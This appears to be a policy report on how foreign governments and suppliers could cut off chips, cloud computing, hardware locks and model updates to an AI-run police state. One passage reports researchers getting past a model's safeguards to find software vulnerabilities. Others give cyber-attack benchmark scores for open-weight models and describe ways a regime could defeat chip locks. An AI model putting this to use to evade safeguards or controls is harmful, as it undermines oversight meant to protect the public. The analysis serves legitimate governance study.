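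A Chinese company trying to match the leading American laboratories would gain little from 2,700 chips. The largest training clusters contain hundreds of thousands of accelerators, with fast connections between them because they have to exchange data constantly. But 2,700 chips would more than replace the 2,000 that the owning state loses each year in the running example. A cluster of 27,000 would still be modest by frontier standards, but that is nearly as many chips as the state owns.

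Smuggled chips are also better suited to inference than to training. A regime can run separate copies of a model on separate servers, so it could use small batches of different chips as they arrived and spread them among several buildings. It could also afford them. At Epoch AI's figure of $25,000 per H100, buying 2,000 a year would cost $50 million, or $150 million if smugglers charged three times as much.

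Smuggling may not be so easy. A small regime would compete for smuggled chips with Chinese companies that have more money and better connections. It would also need a reliable supply for years, and investigators might break up a smuggling network at any time. Smuggling might bring in enough chips to maintain an AI police force, but it would be a slow way to build one. At 2,700 accelerators a year, buying the first 20,000 would take more than seven years, even if none failed in the meantime.

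Better tracking would make smuggling riskier. Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can track processors for American government audits. The Chip Security Act would go further, but *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose its main requirement. That version also accepts "periodic" inspections as a sufficient safeguard. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The main requirement applies when chips are exported or change hands within a foreign country, so it may do little about the many already abroad without tracking devices.

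### China as an alternative supplier

A regime under an American embargo could turn to Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei supplied about 100,000 of its 910B chips and 12,500 of the more powerful 910C in each quarter of 2024, though it warns readers not to take its error ranges too literally. Going by Epoch AI's conversions, a 910C has about 77 per cent of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, and a 910B about 35 per cent. The regime would therefore need about 2,600 910Cs, or 5,700 910Bs, to replace 2,000 H100s.

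China has exported very few AI accelerators so far. Huawei reportedly tried to arrange sales of "small quantities" to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group says these efforts failed under the threat of an American backlash. The US government says that Huawei's Ascend chips contain American technology and that using them breaks its export controls, and it has made some trade deals conditional on alignment with those controls. Chinese companies also want more accelerators than Huawei can make.

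Production should grow. Rhodium Group calculates that in 2027 Chinese fabs could make enough processors for 1.2 million Ascend chips on pessimistic assumptions, and for more than 6 million on optimistic ones. The lower figure assumes that the fabs devote a quarter of their 7-nanometre capacity to accelerators. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory could keep the number of finished chips well below either figure. But even if Huawei completed only 100,000 chips, an order for 2,600 would be less than 3 per cent of its output.

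Huawei's flagship Ascend system also uses 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same amount of computing. This is a serious handicap for a company planning an enormous data centre, but it matters much less to the owning state. By Epoch AI's figures, 20,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts at full load. Huawei systems with the same computing power would therefore draw about 35 megawatts, which most countries could supply for a ruler's police.

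The American pressure that stopped Huawei's sales would also be less effective on an AI-ruled state. The Emirates and Malaysia did not want to lose their access to American chips, but a regime already under embargo has no such access to lose. Whether it got Ascend chips would then depend mostly on China, which could supply a friendly police force with little harm to its own AI industry and would gain leverage by doing so. China exported almost no such chips up to 2026, but that could change within a few years, so it is weak evidence that an American embargo would hold in 2030.

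### The tightest chokepoint for each state

A state that rents computing power is most vulnerable to losing access to accelerators in other people's data centres. The United States held about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China about 15 per cent, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Rhodium Group. Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' combined share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90 per cent. If the renting state is on the embargo list, the November rule also gives Washington leverage over providers in third countries, because they need American chips. The state's realistic alternative is a Chinese provider with spare capacity.

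Finished accelerators are the owning state's tightest chokepoint. The United States can prevent an embargoed state from openly buying them in bulk, but it can much less reliably block the few thousand chips a year that would keep an existing force running. The owning state's drones and robots depend more on China, so a coalition of suppliers without China would have little leverage over their supply.

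A state that makes its own chips is most exposed to a cutoff of lithography machines, including their parts and servicing. Smugglers can hide a server in an ordinary shipment, but a machine for printing advanced chips is as big as a bus and needs the maker's engineers to keep it running. If the state makes processors but not high-bandwidth memory, a cutoff of memory would probably hurt it sooner, because its fabs could keep making processors for years but it could not finish them without the memory.

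## Computing, models and hardware that a supplier can switch off

A supplier can cut off a rented model or a cloud account within hours, because the supplier still controls the machines that run it. Engineers have also designed chips that would shut down unless someone kept renewing their licence, which would extend this control to hardware that a regime has already bought and installed. A foreign government with such a switch would not have to wait years for the ruler's equipment to wear out, but the switch would work only if the ruler still relied on the supplier when the government used it.

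### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The American government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 is the clearest case so far of a state switching off a rented model. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and the company offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

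The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes follow-up tests in which several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, all of them American according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic promised to look for security weaknesses itself, to tell the government about malicious use and to contribute to standards for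 later models.

The Commerce Department relied on two existing powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that the company's products will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had fairly regularly sent these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those concerned particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

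The department also had to treat the use of a model over a network as an export. It had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress would have given it explicit power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. These doubts did not delay the order, because Anthropic complied first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

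Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to use Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. Euronews reported the European Commission's response in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told a G7 meeting that the American reaction was "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to the Grenada Chronicle. More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the controls, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The G7 countries also discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced models.

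IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* explains the order as the work of officials who were worried about a safety problem and used export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available. That explanation is more convincing than the view of some Europeans that the order was aimed at Europe. The allies were not the target, and they got the models back without conceding anything. The episode therefore shows how fast a government can cut off a model, but not whether a targeted government would give in.

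The Fable 5 cutoff is also weak evidence of how much damage a cutoff would do to a police force. The model had been public for three days, so most users had not had time to depend on it, although Woodward and Rogoyski mention businesses that had already built the models into their work and had to stop mid-task. All of Anthropic's older models stayed available. If the renting state had been using one of those to read intercepted messages, its police would have noticed nothing. Washington could have put the older models on the list too, but that would have disrupted many more customers.

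Cutting off a single country should affect fewer people than the June order did. A developer knows from its contracts and invoices which accounts belong to a foreign interior ministry, and can close those without checking anyone's nationality. The ministry could then buy access through a front company or a reseller in another country. To stop that, the developer would need to know who its customers really are, which Anthropic could not establish at short notice in June. Shutting everybody out solved the problem for 19 days, but no government is likely to keep a popular product off the market for a year to cut off one small dictatorship.

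### Who can switch off rented computing

Governments can claim authority over a data centre because it stands on their territory or because one of their companies runs it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how far governments' authority through their companies reaches. They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries, leaving out the United States, and found 775, built or planned, in 123 countries. Few projects had public chip counts, so the researchers used the money invested, $360 billion in all, as a rough measure of computing power.

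| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one project in five, but these included many of the most expensive. American companies accounted for about three quarters of the investment in projects whose operator the researchers could identify. The researchers then added the data centres on American soil, which hold about 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity. On these figures, the United States could claim authority over about 76 per cent of all capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48) and 80 per cent of AI capacity.

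Richardson and colleagues call this an initial estimate. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction. They also found little public information about Chinese data centres, which probably makes the American share look too large, although some of the unidentified operators may be American.

The global share matters less to a particular ruler than which companies operate in his own country. American companies were the only identified operators, by investment, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. Only five countries had both, namely Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. A regime in one of the 26 would have to bring in a provider from outside if Washington turned against it, while one in Ghana or Zambia, where Chinese companies are strong, might have more to fear from Beijing.

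Legal authority over a data centre's operator is also weaker than physical control of the building. If an American company ran a data centre in the ruler's capital and was ordered to stop serving him, he could send police to occupy it. The company could still cancel its engineers' access, withdraw its management software and delete encryption keys held abroad. The regime would then hold thousands of servers with no usable data, and would need skilled staff to wipe them and install its own software. That might take weeks or months, but the ruler would still be much better off than one whose rented servers are in another country. The location of the servers therefore matters as much to the renting state as the provider's nationality.

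Companies can also cut off a state without an order from their own government. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a large scale in Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company had not read the customer's stored data, but Smith said its own business records supported parts of the reporting. Microsoft continued to supply other services to Israel, including cyber security.

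The unit seems to have had plenty of time to prepare. According to *The Guardian*, it moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first report, seven weeks before the announcement, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Copying that much data over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little more than a week. If Microsoft had closed the account on the day it first suspected a problem, the unit could have lost both the recordings and the means of searching them. A public investigation warns the customer in a way that a secret government order would not.

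Microsoft's experience also illustrates how little a provider may know about its customers' work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of technical ways governments might control AI hardware, rates billing and usage records as the monitoring method most readily available now. These show how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. Researchers have used such data to recognise the training of AI models with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work. A police force, however, would mostly run models that are already trained, and a provider could hardly tell from power consumption whether a customer was searching for dissidents or for shoplifters. An outside government that wanted to cut off computing for repression but not for hospitals would need better information than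 the provider normally has.

### Locks on hardware the buyer already owns

A state that owns its accelerators has no cloud account for a supplier to close, so the supplier could switch them off only through something built into the chips or the software that comes with them. The ideas for doing this differ greatly in how close they are to working.

Checking a chip's location would be the easiest. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip returns it signed with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and replies to several servers narrow down the area. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem more distant, but can't make it seem closer than it is. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than a million dollars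 over several years.

Nvidia's H100 already has the secure hardware this requires. By December 2025 the company had built optional location software for its customers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's trade association, of which Nvidia is a member, told Congress that the tracking in the Chip Security Act was "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, that they could do the tracking.

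By detecting smuggled chips, location checks would make it harder for the state to add diverted chips to its stock. They would not help much against the 30,000 accelerators it had bought legally, because those are where the supplier expects them to be. But the checks might give foreign governments a running count of how many of the chips still worked, at least until the ruler disconnected the chips from the outside network.

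A licence that expires would be far more powerful. In one design, a counter on the chip falls as the chip calculates, and a small circuit accepts only licences signed with the right cryptographic key. A valid licence refills the counter. When the counter reaches zero, the circuit blocks part of the chip's logic. Designers have proposed spreading 10,000 such circuits over a single chip, so that an owner would have to defeat all of them to remove the lock. Together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another proposal would let the chip continue at 1 per cent of its normal speed after the licence ran out.

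Under that second proposal, the owning state's 30,000 accelerators would do the work of 300, below the minimum force of 20,000. Even the ruler with 200,000 accelerators, who could otherwise hold out for more than a decade, would have the equivalent of 2,000. He could hold out only until the current licence expired, perhaps a month or two.

With remote disablement, the maker or a government sends a command to stop the chip. This requires a connection to the chip, so a ruler could defeat a simple version by keeping his data centres off the internet. An expiring licence avoids this weakness because the chip stops unless it receives a renewal. Designers have combined expiring licences with location checks in a scheme called region locking, in which a chip stops working unless a check confirms that it is in a permitted country.

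Manufacturers have already locked other machines that were in users' hands. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and driven some of them to Chechnya. The troops then found that someone had disabled the machines remotely. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers pay to unlock. AI accelerators have some of the parts needed for such locks, including secret keys fixed in the chip at the factory, checks that let only signed software start it, and counters that record how many operations it performs. But Nvidia denies that its chips contain a kill switch, and Ansari says expiring licences and remote disablement both still need research and development to withstand a hostile state.

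Any lock on the chips would have to withstand a hostile state. The ruler would have the chips in his own buildings for years, along with thousands of spares to experiment on. If his engineers found a flaw in software that all the chips shared, they could probably unlock every one. A lock spread through the circuits would be harder to remove, but nobody has built one and given it to a capable adversary to attack.

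Locks would also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would then take four more years to become widespread enough. If the companies began in 2027, locked chips would reach that point some time between 2032 and 2035. The owning state's present chips would have no locks. Suppose it lost 2,000 of them a year and replaced them with locked ones. After five years it would have 10,000 locked chips and 20,000 unlocked ones, and the unlocked ones would be just enough for its minimum force. Until then, a foreign government could switch off every locked chip without bringing the regime below that minimum. Soon afterwards, switching them all off would bring the regime below it in a single day.

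### Objections to built-in locks

Importing states object to these mechanisms long before they exist. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches and that adding them would be a bad idea. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that a chip's location can be checked by timing its replies, which requires no kill switch, but that Nvidia treats tracking and back doors as one problem because both could make overseas customers trust it less. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing also denounced the chip bills before Congress.

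The Chip Security Act would not stop chipmakers from adding kill switches voluntarily, although its supporters say it rules them out. The clause quoted in Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. According to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the bill would also require the Commerce Department to assess whether chips need further mechanisms, including ones that slow a chip down or stop it. A foreign buyer could reasonably suspect that the location check is a first step towards a mechanism for disabling chips.

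Security engineers also worry that anyone who stole the key used to sign licences, or blocked delivery of the licences, could threaten every hospital and bank that used the same chips. The risk falls mostly on ordinary customers, who vastly outnumber AI-ruled states.

To make the power to switch off chips more acceptable, some researchers suggest sharing it among several governments. If all of them had to approve each new licence, any one could shut down a ruler's chips by refusing. But if they all had to agree before disabling a chip, the ruler would need only one friendly government to keep his running. Importing states would presumably prefer the second arrangement, which gives outsiders less leverage.

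### Equipment altered before delivery

A foreign intelligence service can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the buyer. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and armed movement, exploded across Lebanon and parts of Syria. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the devices and sold them to Hezbollah through front companies. Hezbollah had chosen pagers partly because it feared Israel was tracking its members' mobile phones.

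The pagers were cheap, and Hezbollah could have bought them from many manufacturers. But a wide choice of suppliers protects a buyer less against tampering than against an embargo, because an attacker needs to compromise only one shipment that the buyer accepts. The owning state's drones and robots would be easier to tamper with than its accelerators in one respect, since a regime under embargo would buy them in small lots through intermediaries it could not check thoroughly.

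American authorities already interfere with some chip shipments in a much milder way. According to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, they have hidden location trackers in shipments they consider likely to end up in China. Smugglers know about the practice. Court documents from one American prosecution, mentioned in The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*, describe a conspirator telling an accomplice to check a shipment for trackers.

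Sabotage of this kind could cut a regime's equipment below its minimum in a day, but it is a poor bargaining tool. A foreign government can't credibly threaten to use a hidden flaw without prompting the ruler to look for it, and once he finds it or the government uses it, he will search everything else he owns. He would probably buy less from abroad and inspect more, both of which would slow his automation. If he came to distrust his drones enough, even without any actual tampering, he might keep more human guards near him, which would benefit his subjects.

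### Moving off foreign services in time

A ruler who planned to control his country through AI would have strong reasons to stop renting it from foreign suppliers first. States have spent heavily to avoid relying on a service that another state could cut off, even if it might never do so. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe, Russia and China developed their own satellite navigation systems in response, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Alternatives to the American AI models appeared much faster after the June 2026 order. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) recounts that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised it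 as free of borders.

Replacing the cloud with its own hardware would cost the renting state far less than a satellite system would. If its minimum force needs 20,000 accelerators at $25,000 each, the chips would cost $500 million, with buildings, networking and power on top. If the state could install 10,000 accelerators a year, a cloud cutoff today would leave it with none, and a cutoff in one year would leave it with half the number it needs. After two years, it would own enough to run its minimum force without the cloud.

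During those two years the ruler would also have least to fear from a cutoff, because he would presumably still have his human police. Losing the cloud would delay his plans and disable some of his surveillance, but officers could still make arrests. The cutoff would threaten his hold on power only if he had dismissed or alienated most of his officers while his machines still ran on foreign servers. He might do that after a failed coup, if he trusted a foreign company more than his officers, but outsiders should not count on it.

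Governments may not foresee the danger of relying on a foreign supplier. Even Israel's Unit 8200, part of one of the most technically capable militaries in the world, put a sensitive surveillance archive on a foreign company's servers in a third country. Renting gave it more storage than it could easily have built for itself. A poorer government with fewer engineers would be more tempted to rent, and might continue for years after it recognised the danger.

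Foreign governments can also prolong the dependence by restricting chip sales. A state that had to rely on smugglers could need seven years or more to replace the computing it rents. A supplier that wanted to keep leverage over a regime it had doubts about could therefore, in principle, rent it computing time but refuse to sell it hardware. Richardson and colleagues similarly describe operators as a complement to export controls, because a government can act through them on chips already installed abroad.

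This policy is morally troubling because the supplier would help run the regime's surveillance until it decided to stop. The supplier would also have to keep the regime from switching to a provider in a rival country. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing leans toward denying service from the start to companies based in arms-embargoed countries. Denial prevents the regime from using the service, but it also means the supplier has nothing to withdraw later.

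The state that owns its hardware has already moved its main computing off rented cloud services, so closing its cloud accounts would barely affect that computing. It may still depend on foreign services that its ruler has overlooked. Its drones might need to log in to the manufacturer's servers before they can fly, its data centres might run management software with a yearly licence, and its police might use a foreign mapping service. Losing any one of these could stop part of the system even if all 30,000 accelerators were working. The regime could find most of these dependencies by disconnecting its police systems from foreign networks for a week or two, while its suppliers were still willing to help repair whatever stopped working. The test would miss software whose licence still had months to run.

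## What an AI model loses when its updates stop

A model's weights do not wear out, and once a regime has copied them, no supplier can take them back. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive, so a ruler could keep spare copies all over the country.

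A copied model can still become less useful to the ruler as changes occur in the software around it, the people it is used to watch and the models other states use.

### Unpatched software, changing people and better rivals

A model needs other software to run, including an operating system, drivers that control the accelerators, and programs that feed it images and messages. Researchers regularly find security flaws in such software, and developers release patches to fix them. A regime that stops receiving patches keeps every flaw discovered after the cutoff. Patches can also help attackers, because a fix shows where the old version was weak. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. A regime cut off from updates would remain exposed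 to such attacks until it wrote its own fix.

The population also changes while the model stays the same. New suspects are easy to handle. A face-matching model converts each face into a list of numbers, and a separate program compares that list with those of wanted people, so the police can add a suspect without changing the model. Changes in language are harder to handle, because a model that reads intercepted messages may miss a code word that people began using after its training ended.

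Opponents would also look for ways to fool the model. A trick that got past one camera would get past every camera running the same software until somebody updated the software. If the police used an open-weight model, exiled dissidents could download it and test disguises or phrases against it on their own computers.

Evasion of this kind could shorten the time the state's hardware lasts. Suppose the owning state's police responded by passing more cases to their best models, and this raised the minimum force from 20,000 accelerators to 25,000. The margin would fall from 10,000 to 5,000. At a loss of 2,000 accelerators a year, the holdout time would drop from five years to two and a half, even though the chips were failing no faster.

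Foreign states, meanwhile, would keep getting better models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which AI models tried to attack a simulated company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. A network that was safe from the models of 2024 might not be safe from those of 2026, even if its defences still worked as before.

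### Policing at home and conflict abroad

An AI model that no longer receives updates could stay good enough to police an unarmed population for many years and still be a poor defence against a foreign state. No country yet polices its population this way, so this argument is based on how the two tasks differ.

A model used for policing has to be good enough to deal with what citizens can do, which changes slowly. A model that can recognise a face, follow a car and summarise a phone call in 2027 can probably still do so in 2032. It can also be useful despite many mistakes. A system that overlooked half the organisers of a demonstration could still direct drones to the square where people gathered, and a ruler who doesn't answer to courts loses little by arresting the wrong person.

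In a conflict between states, whether a model is good enough depends on the opponent's technology. A foreign military could use newer models to break into networks, plan operations and direct its own drones. The state's older model might work as well as it did on the day updates stopped and still be outmatched. Foreign intervention is the danger that automation does least to remove, so a ruler safe from his own people might become easier for outsiders to overthrow.

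The two tasks can't be separated completely, because the police system is itself a target. A foreign intelligence service that broke into the network commanding the drones could ground them all, however well the model recognised faces. This would be sabotage rather than leverage, but a long embargo would make it easier by leaving the network's defences out of date. Outsiders could also give the ruler's opponents better tools, or weapons, and the system would then no longer be policing an unarmed population.

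The danger to the state would depend partly on how carefully it maintained its systems. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run attacks seen so far used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and did not get into well-maintained networks. But they also mention that an Anthropic model had found critical flaws by itself in every major operating system and browser. Good maintenance will protect a network less if attackers can easily find flaws that nobody has patched.

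### Open-weight models as a substitute

A regime that loses access to closed models can download newer open-weight ones. These would replace the closed models well in police work, but less well in cyber defence.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) used two tests. The first had 41 tasks, each giving the model a known software flaw from which to build an attack. The second used a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American models' average score on the 41 tasks comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

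| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 41 attack-building tasks | 32% | 76% on average |
| Tasks that ended in full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the simulated attack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Completed simulated attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the most capable |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on the 41 tasks and reached step 11 on average. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. The results are therefore better evidence of how the models compare than of what any of them could do to a real ministry.

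The gap in these results narrowed within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it came behind only two American models in a comparison on the same kind of attack-building task. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it could build complete attacks without human help, which Kimi K3 had failed to do in July. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models and may want open ones to look dangerous, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

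Researchers also measure the gap in time, as how long ago the best closed models were at the level open ones have now reached. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which predates the release of Kimi K3's weights, put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Barry later used a different index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Because the methods differ, the two results don't show whether the lag grew or shrank over the summer.

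The lag is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks the models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest estimate, based on when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

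Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Such a lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. If the owning state had saved Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December and then received no newer model for two years, it would be about two years and three months behind. If it could keep downloading new models, it would stay within several months of the best public models for as long as the present pattern lasted.

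Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. This matters more in a conflict than in police work, because a foreign government might have access to models the public can't use. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners.

New open-weight models could also make the state's hardware last longer. If a smaller model did the same police work on half as many chips, the minimum force would fall from 20,000 accelerators to 10,000, and the holdout time at 2,000 losses a year would double from five years to ten. An embargo on chips alone would not stop the state from obtaining such a model.

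### Dependence on publishers and their chips

Suppliers can't easily withhold open-weight models from one country, because anyone can copy a public file and pass it on. To deny a model to one ruler, the developer would have to stop publishing it for everybody. The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the knowledge spread anyway, and that the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

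Developers may still decide to stop publishing weights, or governments may make them stop. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's cyber abilities, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners. A company could extend such a delay indefinitely for its most dangerous models. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not bind a ruler already under embargo, but it could hurt him indirectly if developers lost so many customers that they stopped publishing. Woodward and Rogoyski think that China might also restrict its own companies' models, for instance if someone used one to attack Chinese interests.

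The companies that publish these models also need chips, and many of those are American. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips in data centres outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that its developer, Moonshot, then had too little computing power to meet demand for the model and stopped accepting new subscribers within days of the launch.

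The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing now threatens that supply. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely. If the state relied only on Moonshot, and each new model came out 64 days behind the closed ones, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the state's model would be about eight months behind just before each replacement arrived. With yearly releases, that lag would grow to about fourteen months. The extra six months might weaken cyber defence but would hardly affect police work.

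Open-weight developers also use distillation, which means training their own models on answers from more capable closed competitors. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. American companies have got better at preventing this, and a source told The Business Times that their safeguards were partly to blame for delays to Z.ai's next flagship model. An American measure aimed at Chinese companies could therefore slow the supply of models to a small dictatorship uninvolved in the dispute.

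The weights are also of little use without the hardware to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 connected accelerators for Kimi K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski mention this requirement as a limit on using open-weight models as a fallback. The owning state's minimum of 20,000 accelerators could run about 310 such installations, each handling many requests at once, if its chips were powerful enough. A state that had rented all its computing power until the cutoff could download the same weights but would have no hardware to run them.

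### What the owning state could do for itself

A state that owns its model could fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples. Woodward and Rogoyski, who write about how friendly countries can protect themselves, estimate that adapting a model to a national language or a special purpose costs less than $10 million. A regime could use the same technique to train its model to recognize new slang or new ways people hide their faces.

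To retrain the model, the state would need fresh examples of whatever the model was missing, which the model could not supply. If the police trained it only on people it had already caught, it would go on missing those who had learned to evade it. The police would have to get the examples from informers, interrogations or seized phones, and a regime that had dismissed most of its human police might have too few of these.

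Training a replacement from scratch is a more distant possibility, though it gets easier over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years the same result would take an eighth as much. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. The owning state could use its 10,000 spare accelerators for this, as long as its engineers could still follow foreign research.

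An embargoed state could still patch open-source programs, because their developers publish fixes along with the code. It would have more trouble patching the software inside the accelerators. These chips start only software that the maker has signed, so the state might find a flaw and write a correction but be unable to install it. It could then only limit the damage, for example by keeping those machines off outside networks.

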